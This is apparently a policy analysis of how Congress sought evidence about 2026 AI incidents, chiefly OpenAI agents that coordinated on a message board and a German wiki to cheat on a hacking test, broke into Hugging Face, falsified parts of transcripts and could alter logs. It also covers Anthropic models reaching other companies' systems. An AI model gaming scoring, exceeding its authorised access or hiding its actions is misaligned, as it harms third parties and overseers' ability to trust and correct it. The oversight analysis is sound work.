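On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. That question is sensible, but it is also the most likely to have an answer OpenAI would like, since a company can replace a flawed test more easily than it can fix a model.

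OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It told the team that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The team had no remit to check the start date, and nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later.

The original plan gave the team two days in OpenAI's offices. After the team's draft reports raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for two days each time. These visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can show what the attackers did, but not how many other agents found the message board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196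 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The team already had some of these. Altogether it reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

The team then tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if it had matched all 100, about 3% of the messages could plausibly have come from agents it didn't know about. The check was still a good one, because if OpenAI had held back the transcripts of a large group of active agents, the board would have contained messages with no matching transcript. The test can't detect agents that read the board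 and joined the attack without posting.

TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* points to a second source of evidence, Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI did not select those records. Comparing them with the transcripts action by action would be the best way to check whether OpenAI had handed over everything about the attack itself.

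The team could not run the unreleased model that was the main one involved in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly. METR had wanted more access. On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, it published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this included the ability to search training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

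OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. It allowed the team to quote 30 passages of the models' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers cannot check this themselves.

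METR took no payment, but it wrote that it was aware its conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Few investigators would volunteer this, and METR's candor makes the report more trustworthy, although the influence it disclosed makes the report less so. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the same point more bluntly in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), saying that METR's access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion and that METR wants to keep it.

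### What the team could not determine

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. METR's team therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The team spot-checked the model's work and found errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The team noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected any. Using another company's model would have partly addressed this worry, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to process its transcripts.

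The records may have been altered. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had enough control of the underlying system to change or delete messages fairly easily. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but could not rule it out. It also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious experiments. The 7% would not include any falsification good enough to fool the team, although the team reasonably expected that it would have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had produced one.

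The end date left a larger gap. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, but METR's team had no transcripts from that episode. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on what the models had done inside its network, but OpenAI chose the firm, and the public knows about the firm's work mainly from OpenAI's description. Those six days may be more important than the attack on Hugging Face to anyone worried about AI systems escaping their developers' control.

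Several other questions were outside the agreed terms. The team did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. It also did not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else or would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. His criticism seems a little harsh on the narrow questions the team answered, because it kept asking for better data and got it, but he is right about the questions it had no permission to ask.

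### Posts that anyone could read

Nine days after the two reports came out, Reuters published an article by Seetharaman and Satter about a separate incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* described how researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. CPO Magazine later reported about 18,000 posts. The agents had used the site as a message board, largely to share ways of cheating on tests.

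Without access to OpenAI, the researchers worked from the public pages and server logs, and they published their evidence. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", which would be weak evidence alone because anyone can choose a username. The logs provided stronger evidence. Much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and the researchers saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters article appeared.

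According to Willison's timeline, the agents arrived on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They had stopped by 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Nearly all of this happened before 26 June, the start of the period METR could examine. A footnote in METR's report says several OpenAI researchers had told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the team had no mandate to follow this up.

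It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Reuters' sources said officials had known about it for some weeks before the article. The Nightingale researchers think it was earlier, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. If they are right, somebody at the company had seen agents coordinating on an outside website before the Hugging Face attack began. According to Nolan, OpenAI's public statement did not give a date.

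Four people also told Reuters that attempts inside OpenAI to widen its investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. METR could have helped settle the dispute if its terms had covered OpenAI's own inquiry.

OpenAI argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Both points are partly fair, since no federal law required OpenAI to tell Congress about the wiki, and a report on one incident need not cover unrelated ones. But a senator who read both August reports to find out what OpenAI's agents had been doing that summer would not have learned of thousands of public posts. European law requires serious incidents to be reported, and the European Commission confirmed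 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, without saying when.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had found 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. The researchers could establish what the agents had posted but not why. According to CPO Magazine, they acknowledged that records of the models' internal reasoning, which only OpenAI has, would clarify this.

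### A hearing without Altman

On 10 September, after two senators wrote to Altman about the breach, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Evans also called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI. His description of the report seems accurate, but OpenAI decided what went into it, and even a detailed report can omit what a senator most wants to know.

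Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, held his hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. The witnesses included Painter, a law professor, a security executive, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models.

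Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability, that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, and that about 700 took part in the breach. He said the agents wanted to cheat on the test and hide that they had done so, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed from AI systems. He also called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

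Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents there had been, because companies may never report many of them, the wiki being a recent example.

Hawley was more interested in making developers liable for damage their agents cause, a position that puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor, thought existing negligence law might already offer a way to hold them liable. But a victim would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, which requires knowing how good its safeguards were and how quickly it responded to warnings. METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards or OpenAI's response. Under Hawley's rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", a court could ignore carelessness but would still need to know the extent of the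 damage, which METR had not assessed either.

### What the outside witness added

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR's team concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing answers was secondary. This could have wider consequences than cheating on one test, because hundreds of agents were studying how to deceive the scoring system, and a method for doing so could spoil many results, including ones that companies later report to Congress.

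OpenAI might have corrected its account on its own, since its investigation was still under way. But Painter could give senators the less flattering version without having to defend the company, and they could check his evidence against the 91 pages METR had published. In 2023, Amodei gave the Senate one paragraph on his biology study and no comparable document. Painter could also describe the limits of the work because METR had listed them.

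He was not one of the three people who had read the transcripts, so the senators heard about OpenAI's records at second hand. His figures also varied in how much they depended on the company:

| Painter's figure | Where METR's team got it | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 agents launched | Presumably from OpenAI, since the team had only about 1,300 transcripts | A different view of which runs belonged to the test |
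| About 1,200 on the message board | Transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for the board | Missing transcripts |
| More than 70,000 messages and files | The team's own count, from OpenAI's copy of the board | Deleted messages |
| About 700 in the breach | Transcripts and messages, analysed largely by GPT-5.6 Sol | Misreadings, and attackers that never used the board |

The first figure, 10,000 agents, is the least certain. In August METR had written that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. Painter may have been counting fewer models or a shorter period. If the total was 10,000, 7% of the agents joined the attack, and if it was 30,000, 2.3% did. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often such agents misbehave, because the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those that had unintentionally received an impossible task. A senator would learn more from the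 share of agents with impossible tasks that turned to cheating, but calculating it would require OpenAI's records of every run.

Altman's absence mattered most for questions about OpenAI itself. From METR's investigation, Painter could not have told the senators when OpenAI's staff first saw the wiki, what happened in OpenAI's systems after 13 July, or who had objected to a wider inquiry. An executive might have refused to answer or answered vaguely, but that response would have been on the record.

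Outside investigators may also find future incidents harder to reconstruct, even with full access. METR's conclusions about motive relied heavily on what the models had written while reasoning. Nolan reported that when OpenAI tested Astra, the model it was releasing that September, it found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that humans could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that this had already happened a year earlier.

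Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in specialists such as METR. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. This is true of OpenAI's records, though Hugging Face examined its own side of the attack without asking anyone. Alabama's attorney general had already tried to get OpenAI's records by subpoena in August.

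## Members' requests for the underlying data

Members of Congress requested the data by letter, whereas Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI's records. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a congressional committee had subpoenaed OpenAI or Anthropic over that summer's incidents. The known replies to the letters contain explanations and a few figures, but no logs, prompts or transcripts.

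| Date | Who asked | Power to compel | What they wanted | Deadline | Known reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 May 2023 | Four senators | None individually | Altman's answers to written questions | | Answers in the hearing record |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators | None individually | OpenAI's answers to 12 questions on safety and employment | 13 August | Assurances, on 31 July |
| After 25 June 2025 | Reps. Moulton and Stevens | None individually | Clark's answers to seven questions | | Answers on 10 September, with some test results |
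| 18 September 2025 | Sen. Hawley, subcommittee chair | Could seek a subpoena | Documents on chatbots from five companies | 17 October | None known |
| 30 September 2025 | Sens. Cassidy, committee chair, and Hawley | Could seek a subpoena | OpenAI's answers to six questions on young users | 15 October | None known |
| After 17 December 2025 | Rep. Walkinshaw | None individually | Graham's answer to one question | | Answer in the hearing record |
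| 31 July 2026 | Reps. Ogles, subcommittee chair, and Ramirez | Could seek a subpoena | A briefing from OpenAI | As soon as possible | None known |
| 10 August 2026 | 29 House Democrats | None | OpenAI's logs and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | Partial answers on 31 August, no logs |
| 10 August 2026 | 22 House Democrats | None | Anthropic's logs and answers | 24 August | Partial answers on 24 August, no logs |
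| 2 September 2026 | Rep. Casar | None | The missing answers from both companies | 15 September | None known |
| 9 September 2026 | Sen. Blumenthal | None | OpenAI's answers to seven questions | 24 September | None known |
| 9 September 2026 | Sen. Hawley, subcommittee chair | Could seek a subpoena | OpenAI's documents and answers to 16 questions | 1 October | OpenAI agreed to answer in writing, Hawley said |
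| 29 October 2026 | 20 House Democrats | None | OpenAI's answers to 11 sets of questions | 13 November | None known |

Companies can reply privately, so "none known" does not mean that they ignored the request.

### Written questions after hearings

Senators sent Altman written questions after his 2023 hearing but sent Amodei none, although Amodei's biology finding was the one that most needed them.

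Members can obtain company data through written questions, as Representative Haley Stevens did from Anthropic's Jack Clark in 2025. Stevens wrote that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" requests about biological weapons that DeepSeek's model would answer. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied with Anthropic's test results, in which two Claude 4 models had refused only about half of the questions. The results contradicted her premise, though Clark didn't point this out.

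Clark gave the totals without the questions, the models' answers or the rule for deciding what counted as a refusal. Stevens hadn't asked for any of these. She did ask how the government could keep such tests confidential so that developers couldn't game them, which is a sensible concern but a reason to disclose less.

He also wrote that, by Anthropic's assessment, DeepSeek's first R1 model had temporarily cut America's lead over China from 18 months to six. He named some of the benchmarks Anthropic had used but did not explain how the company had converted the scores into months. The estimate supported his argument for tighter controls on chips.

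After the December 2025 hearing, Logan Graham received only one written question, from Representative James Walkinshaw, about quantum computing. The committee could easily have also asked how Anthropic had measured Claude's share of the work in the espionage campaign.

### Letters about safety practices, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman about press reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Mark Warner, one of the five, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time but signed as an individual senator.

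Several of the 12 questions in the letter (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024) can be answered yes or no, such as whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release. The most searching question, which would need numbers to answer properly, is what misuse OpenAI had seen since releasing its latest models and how large a problem would have to be before its monitoring was very likely to catch it.

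Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to NDTV (2024), he reaffirmed a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years. He also said that OpenAI would not enforce most of the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it.

OpenAI's 20% promise, made in July 2023, covered only the computing power it had secured by then. If its computing power had since tripled, 20% of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise, so Kwon could confirm the promise without giving a figure.

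Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to OpenAI that summer about agreements that might stop employees from reporting problems to regulators. He cited a *Washington Post* report that the company's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised similar concerns about the agreements. These letters were another way to seek the evidence, because employees who have seen a test can tell Congress what the company's summary leaves out.

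In September 2025, after three parents told his Judiciary subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children, Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for all communications related to their chatbot policies (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, which removed one of the easiest grounds for refusing.

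Twelve days later he and Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, sent OpenAI a letter with six questions (Senate HELP Committee, 2025). One was "Does OpenAI have internal procedures in place to identify and track adverse events?" OpenAI could truthfully answer yes even if a single employee tracked them in a spreadsheet. The senators would have learned more by asking how many adverse events the company had recorded that year and how it defined them.

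Hawley's document request was too broad. At a company the size of Google, "all communications" on a subject could mean hundreds of thousands of emails. The company's lawyers can reasonably spend months negotiating over such a request, and if they comply, the subcommittee's staff may get far more than they can read.

### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July 2026, ten days after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They requested a briefing but no documents (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). A good briefing might have told them a lot, but it would not have given them anything to show an independent expert.

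Ramirez also signed a much more demanding letter on 10 August, led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. In it, 29 Democrats ask OpenAI to publicly release its logs of the incident and to answer 23 questions, many with several parts, within two weeks (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

In most of their questions, the members asked for a narrative. Question 5 is about when OpenAI could have halted the incident, and question 7 is about what it is doing to prevent another. OpenAI could answer both in good faith with a few paragraphs that nobody outside the company could test. The members also wanted OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no recurrence, but no engineer could honestly promise that.

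Some requests are for a count. In question 13, the members asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed. Only OpenAI could compile that count, but outsiders might be able to show that it was too low, because some incidents leave traces on other people's computers.

The members requested underlying data only in question 12, which asks for the task prompt, the scoring incentives and the reasoning traces the models wrote as they worked. But they let OpenAI send the traces "or characterize in detail what those traces show", and a company that doesn't want to hand over its traces will naturally choose the second option.

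OpenAI replied a week late and did not send the logs. According to Casar (2026), it instead referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post, the review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the members it was building automated shutdown procedures. In the meantime, its alerts went to staff, who would pause the activity unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This describes how the process is supposed to work, while records of past alerts would show how often staff had met the 30-minute limit.

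Casar called the reply insufficient. He listed unanswered questions relating to nine of the original 23, but did not present the list as complete. By then, the reports by OpenAI and METR had covered much of what the members had asked about the incident itself.

OpenAI had not named any law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information, or said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. Casar noted that a footnote in the company's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

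A full answer to question 13 would probably have had to include the German wiki. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials knew about it by then.

Question 6 was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company about the risk of such an incident. In October, Casar and 19 colleagues wrote again, citing a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the employees' complaint that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

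The members wrote that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings. If the newspaper's report is right, this omission is more serious than the missing logs, because security can justify withholding a transcript, but it is hard to see how it could justify not disclosing that employees had raised concerns. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the warnings, which is one reason to ask for the internal messages as well as an account of them.

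The October letter was mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired after finding that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the METR review. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Whoever is right, other employees will probably be less willing to talk to outsiders, including Congress, and members will depend more on the company's official replies.

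### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models got into the systems of three other companies during testing. A letter to the company drew 22 signatures, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic replied on time but also left out the logs, and Casar (2026) wrote that it had failed to answer most of the questions fully. For example, it hadn't explained how one of its models tried to obtain money or how close the model came to succeeding.

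Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Casar asked which models, dates and types of test these runs covered. These details matter because in many tests a model may have no realistic way of reaching another company's systems. If only 3,000 of the runs had given the model a way to do so, the rate would be one in 1,000.

Anthropic's reply contained some embarrassing facts. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. In one case, the Mythos 5 model reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

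Anthropic also assured Casar that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior". He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. That is true, but the logs alone wouldn't be enough, because they only show what the models did during the tests. To test the claim, someone would have to rerun the same situations with the safeguards switched on.

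Anthropic had run some follow-up experiments, including resampling, which generally means restarting a model many times from the same point in a transcript to see how often it takes the same action. Casar complained that the company had given him very little information about the results. Anthropic had also committed to an independent review by METR, and Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full.

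### What a chair can do

Casar and Matsui were in the minority party. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that minority members can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Casar therefore sent a third letter on 10 August to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath.

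A company can legally ignore a letter from minority-party members, but it risks bad publicity and may face those members as committee chairs if their party wins the next election.

A chair can call a hearing, assign staff to an investigation and start the subpoena process. Each committee's rules determine whether the chair can issue a subpoena alone or needs a vote or the senior minority member's agreement. If the recipient refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena, but this can take years.

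An official investigation also makes a false answer riskier for the company, because the federal false-statements law applies much more clearly to an inquiry opened by a subcommittee chair than to a letter from 29 members acting on their own.

Two senators, one from each party, wrote to Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), who no longer chaired the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in 2023, sent seven questions. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and whether both groups had received unrestricted access to the logs for the whole incident. METR had already answered the second question in its report, which described the limits on dates and access. METR could probably have helped answer the first too, and senators had a chance to ask its president, Chris Painter, when he testified three weeks later.

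The other letter came from Hawley, who had opened an investigation as chair of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. He wanted answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. The request covered internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

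The internal communications are probably the most valuable item on Hawley's list. OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline, so The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argues that the useful questions were why it restarted the tests on 8 July and who authorised the restart. METR's investigators had no remit to answer either question. A senator would need the internal messages or a witness involved in the decision.

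Altman declined to testify. Hawley said OpenAI had agreed to answer lawmakers' questions in writing instead (Jha, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing*). Written answers are a poor way to establish who made a decision and why, because lawyers can draft them and a senator who gets a vague answer has to send another letter to follow up.

Altman had been easier to see in private. He met Johnson in June and told Congress that it should fund AI testing rather than require the government to approve models. In July he was due to brief lawmakers on models that OpenAI had not released. An executive has much more control over the subject at meetings like these, and members can't easily hold him to what he said because there is no oath or transcript.

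Hawley had the same problem in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify about Meta's chatbots. He could have sought a subpoena in both cases, but there is no public sign that he did. Executives have little reason to accept invitations from a chair who never uses that power.

### Reasons for withholding records

Casar's follow-up letters mention no reason from OpenAI or Anthropic for withholding the logs. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News in August that the company was still reviewing the incident and would give state attorneys general a technical report afterwards. The review was a reasonable ground for delay, but only until the report came out on 26 August.

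Security is a stronger reason to withhold the logs, which may show how to exploit software flaws that other companies haven't yet fixed and may contain passwords that still work. OpenAI could remove those passages, or wait until the flaws were fixed and the passwords changed.

It would also have to protect the privacy of anyone whose personal information the agents had copied. Removing all of that information would be slow, because some of the transcripts run to millions of words.

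Trade secrets are also a real concern, because competitors could use detailed reasoning traces to train their own models, or learn from the prompts how OpenAI tests its systems. A confidentiality agreement like the one Hawley offered in 2025 would largely address this by letting congressional staff read the material without showing it to competitors.

OpenAI also faced growing legal risks. Forty-two attorneys general had opened an investigation by September, The Next Web reported. On 29 September an advocacy group sued the company under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems, according to Liu. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", but its lawyers would still worry that the other side could use whatever the company released. Congress can't sensibly wait for the lawsuits to end, since they could last for years.

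All four reasons are much better arguments against publishing the logs than against showing them to a committee. Casar and his colleagues asked for public release, which was the easiest demand to refuse. They could have asked OpenAI to let a committee's technical advisers read the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR had seen, on similar terms. OpenAI would have found that harder to refuse because it had already let outsiders read them.

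OpenAI might want to keep the task prompt and scoring rules private so that it could reuse the test, but its own report and METR's had already described them. The prompt and rules are probably short enough to check for secrets in an afternoon, and outside researchers could use them to judge how much the test itself had encouraged the agents to cheat.

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their letters, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. One of its proposals would require companies to give written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had not answered Casar's question about how often that had happened.

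## Companies grading their own systems

OpenAI and Anthropic choose how to test their models, when to stop testing and how to describe the results before they decide what to tell Congress. They also sell these models, and a finding can affect their sales, their legal liability and the rules that Congress writes for them and their competitors.

### From choosing a test to publishing the result

Anthropic's attempt to measure the speed of its own research is a good example, because METR later examined the same evidence. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI development until people can't keep it safe. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as the point where this might start to be a problem, and concluded that it had not reached that point, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*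 (2026).

The company chose to measure the pace with its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate from that index was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An honest analyst could therefore have put Anthropic well below its threshold or well above it.

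An AI company that cites its own research also runs the tests and counts the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer, and criticised the survey's size and framing. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

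A company's decision about when to stop searching also affects what it reports. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its models, but it missed a set of transcripts that staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It had a good reason for the narrower first search, because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the official total might still be three without METR's review.

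A company can also bias a result by stopping its tests when it likes the answer. Suppose a model's true risk is exactly at the company's threshold, so that each test is equally likely to come out above or below it. If the company stops at the first reassuring result, and otherwise adjusts the test and tries again, it has an 87.5% chance of getting a reassuring result within three attempts, without falsifying anything. A company that wanted an alarming headline could instead stop at the first alarming result.

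A company that grades its own system also chooses how to word the result. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that its estimate was so close to two.

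Finally, the company decides what to release, and if it withholds the details, outsiders may be unable to tell a good study from a bad one. Amodei's single paragraph on biology in 2023 may have summarised excellent work, but readers couldn't judge that from the paragraph alone.

### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

A company has an incentive to report that its model is safe, because customers are then more likely to buy it and people who sue the company have less to quote in court. Gary Marcus made this criticism in 2023 when he told senators that the industry's preferred plan amounted to "trust us". Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

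OpenAI addresses this concern by using outside testers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company says that their assessments protect against "self-confirmation" and that it never makes payment depend on the result. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer, because OpenAI still chooses the testers.

Other critics think the companies exaggerate the danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy on social media that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He accused them of using dubious studies to scare everyone so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.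 Meta had released many of its models openly, so it had a stake in the argument too.

Amodei replied to Sacks that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This answers Sacks's concern about startups better than it answers LeCun, since Meta earns far more than that. His reply also doesn't address chip controls, which Anthropic's witnesses cited the hacking campaign to support in December 2025 and which would hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

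Alarm about a model can also help sell it. After the closed Mythos demonstration, one committee aide stressed how urgently federal agencies needed the best American models.

But warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after its own tests found that the model had made significant progress in hacking and coding, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Later that month it slowed its wider development work and delayed a model release, citing safety, X-Risk Daily reported. Anthropic had spent months telling officials how dangerous its best models could be before the June order that led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its warnings may not have caused that order, but a company that emphasizes the dangers of its models makes this sort of response more likely.

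These costs are decent evidence that the warnings aren't only marketing. They don't rule out a commercial motive, since the company may not have expected the costs or may have thought the publicity was worth them.

The two incentives can also work together. The most convenient story for an AI company is that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous and the company is careful enough to be trusted with it. The Mythos demonstration fitted this story because the model robbed a test bank and then repaired the flaw it had used.

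Some disclosures are unfavourable to the company that makes them. In an August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models acting against people's wishes from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving its own models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report also covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and another in which Anthropic had directly trained a model on misbehaviour. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained commercially from publishing either case, apart from a reputation for candour.

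### Evidence from drug and device trials

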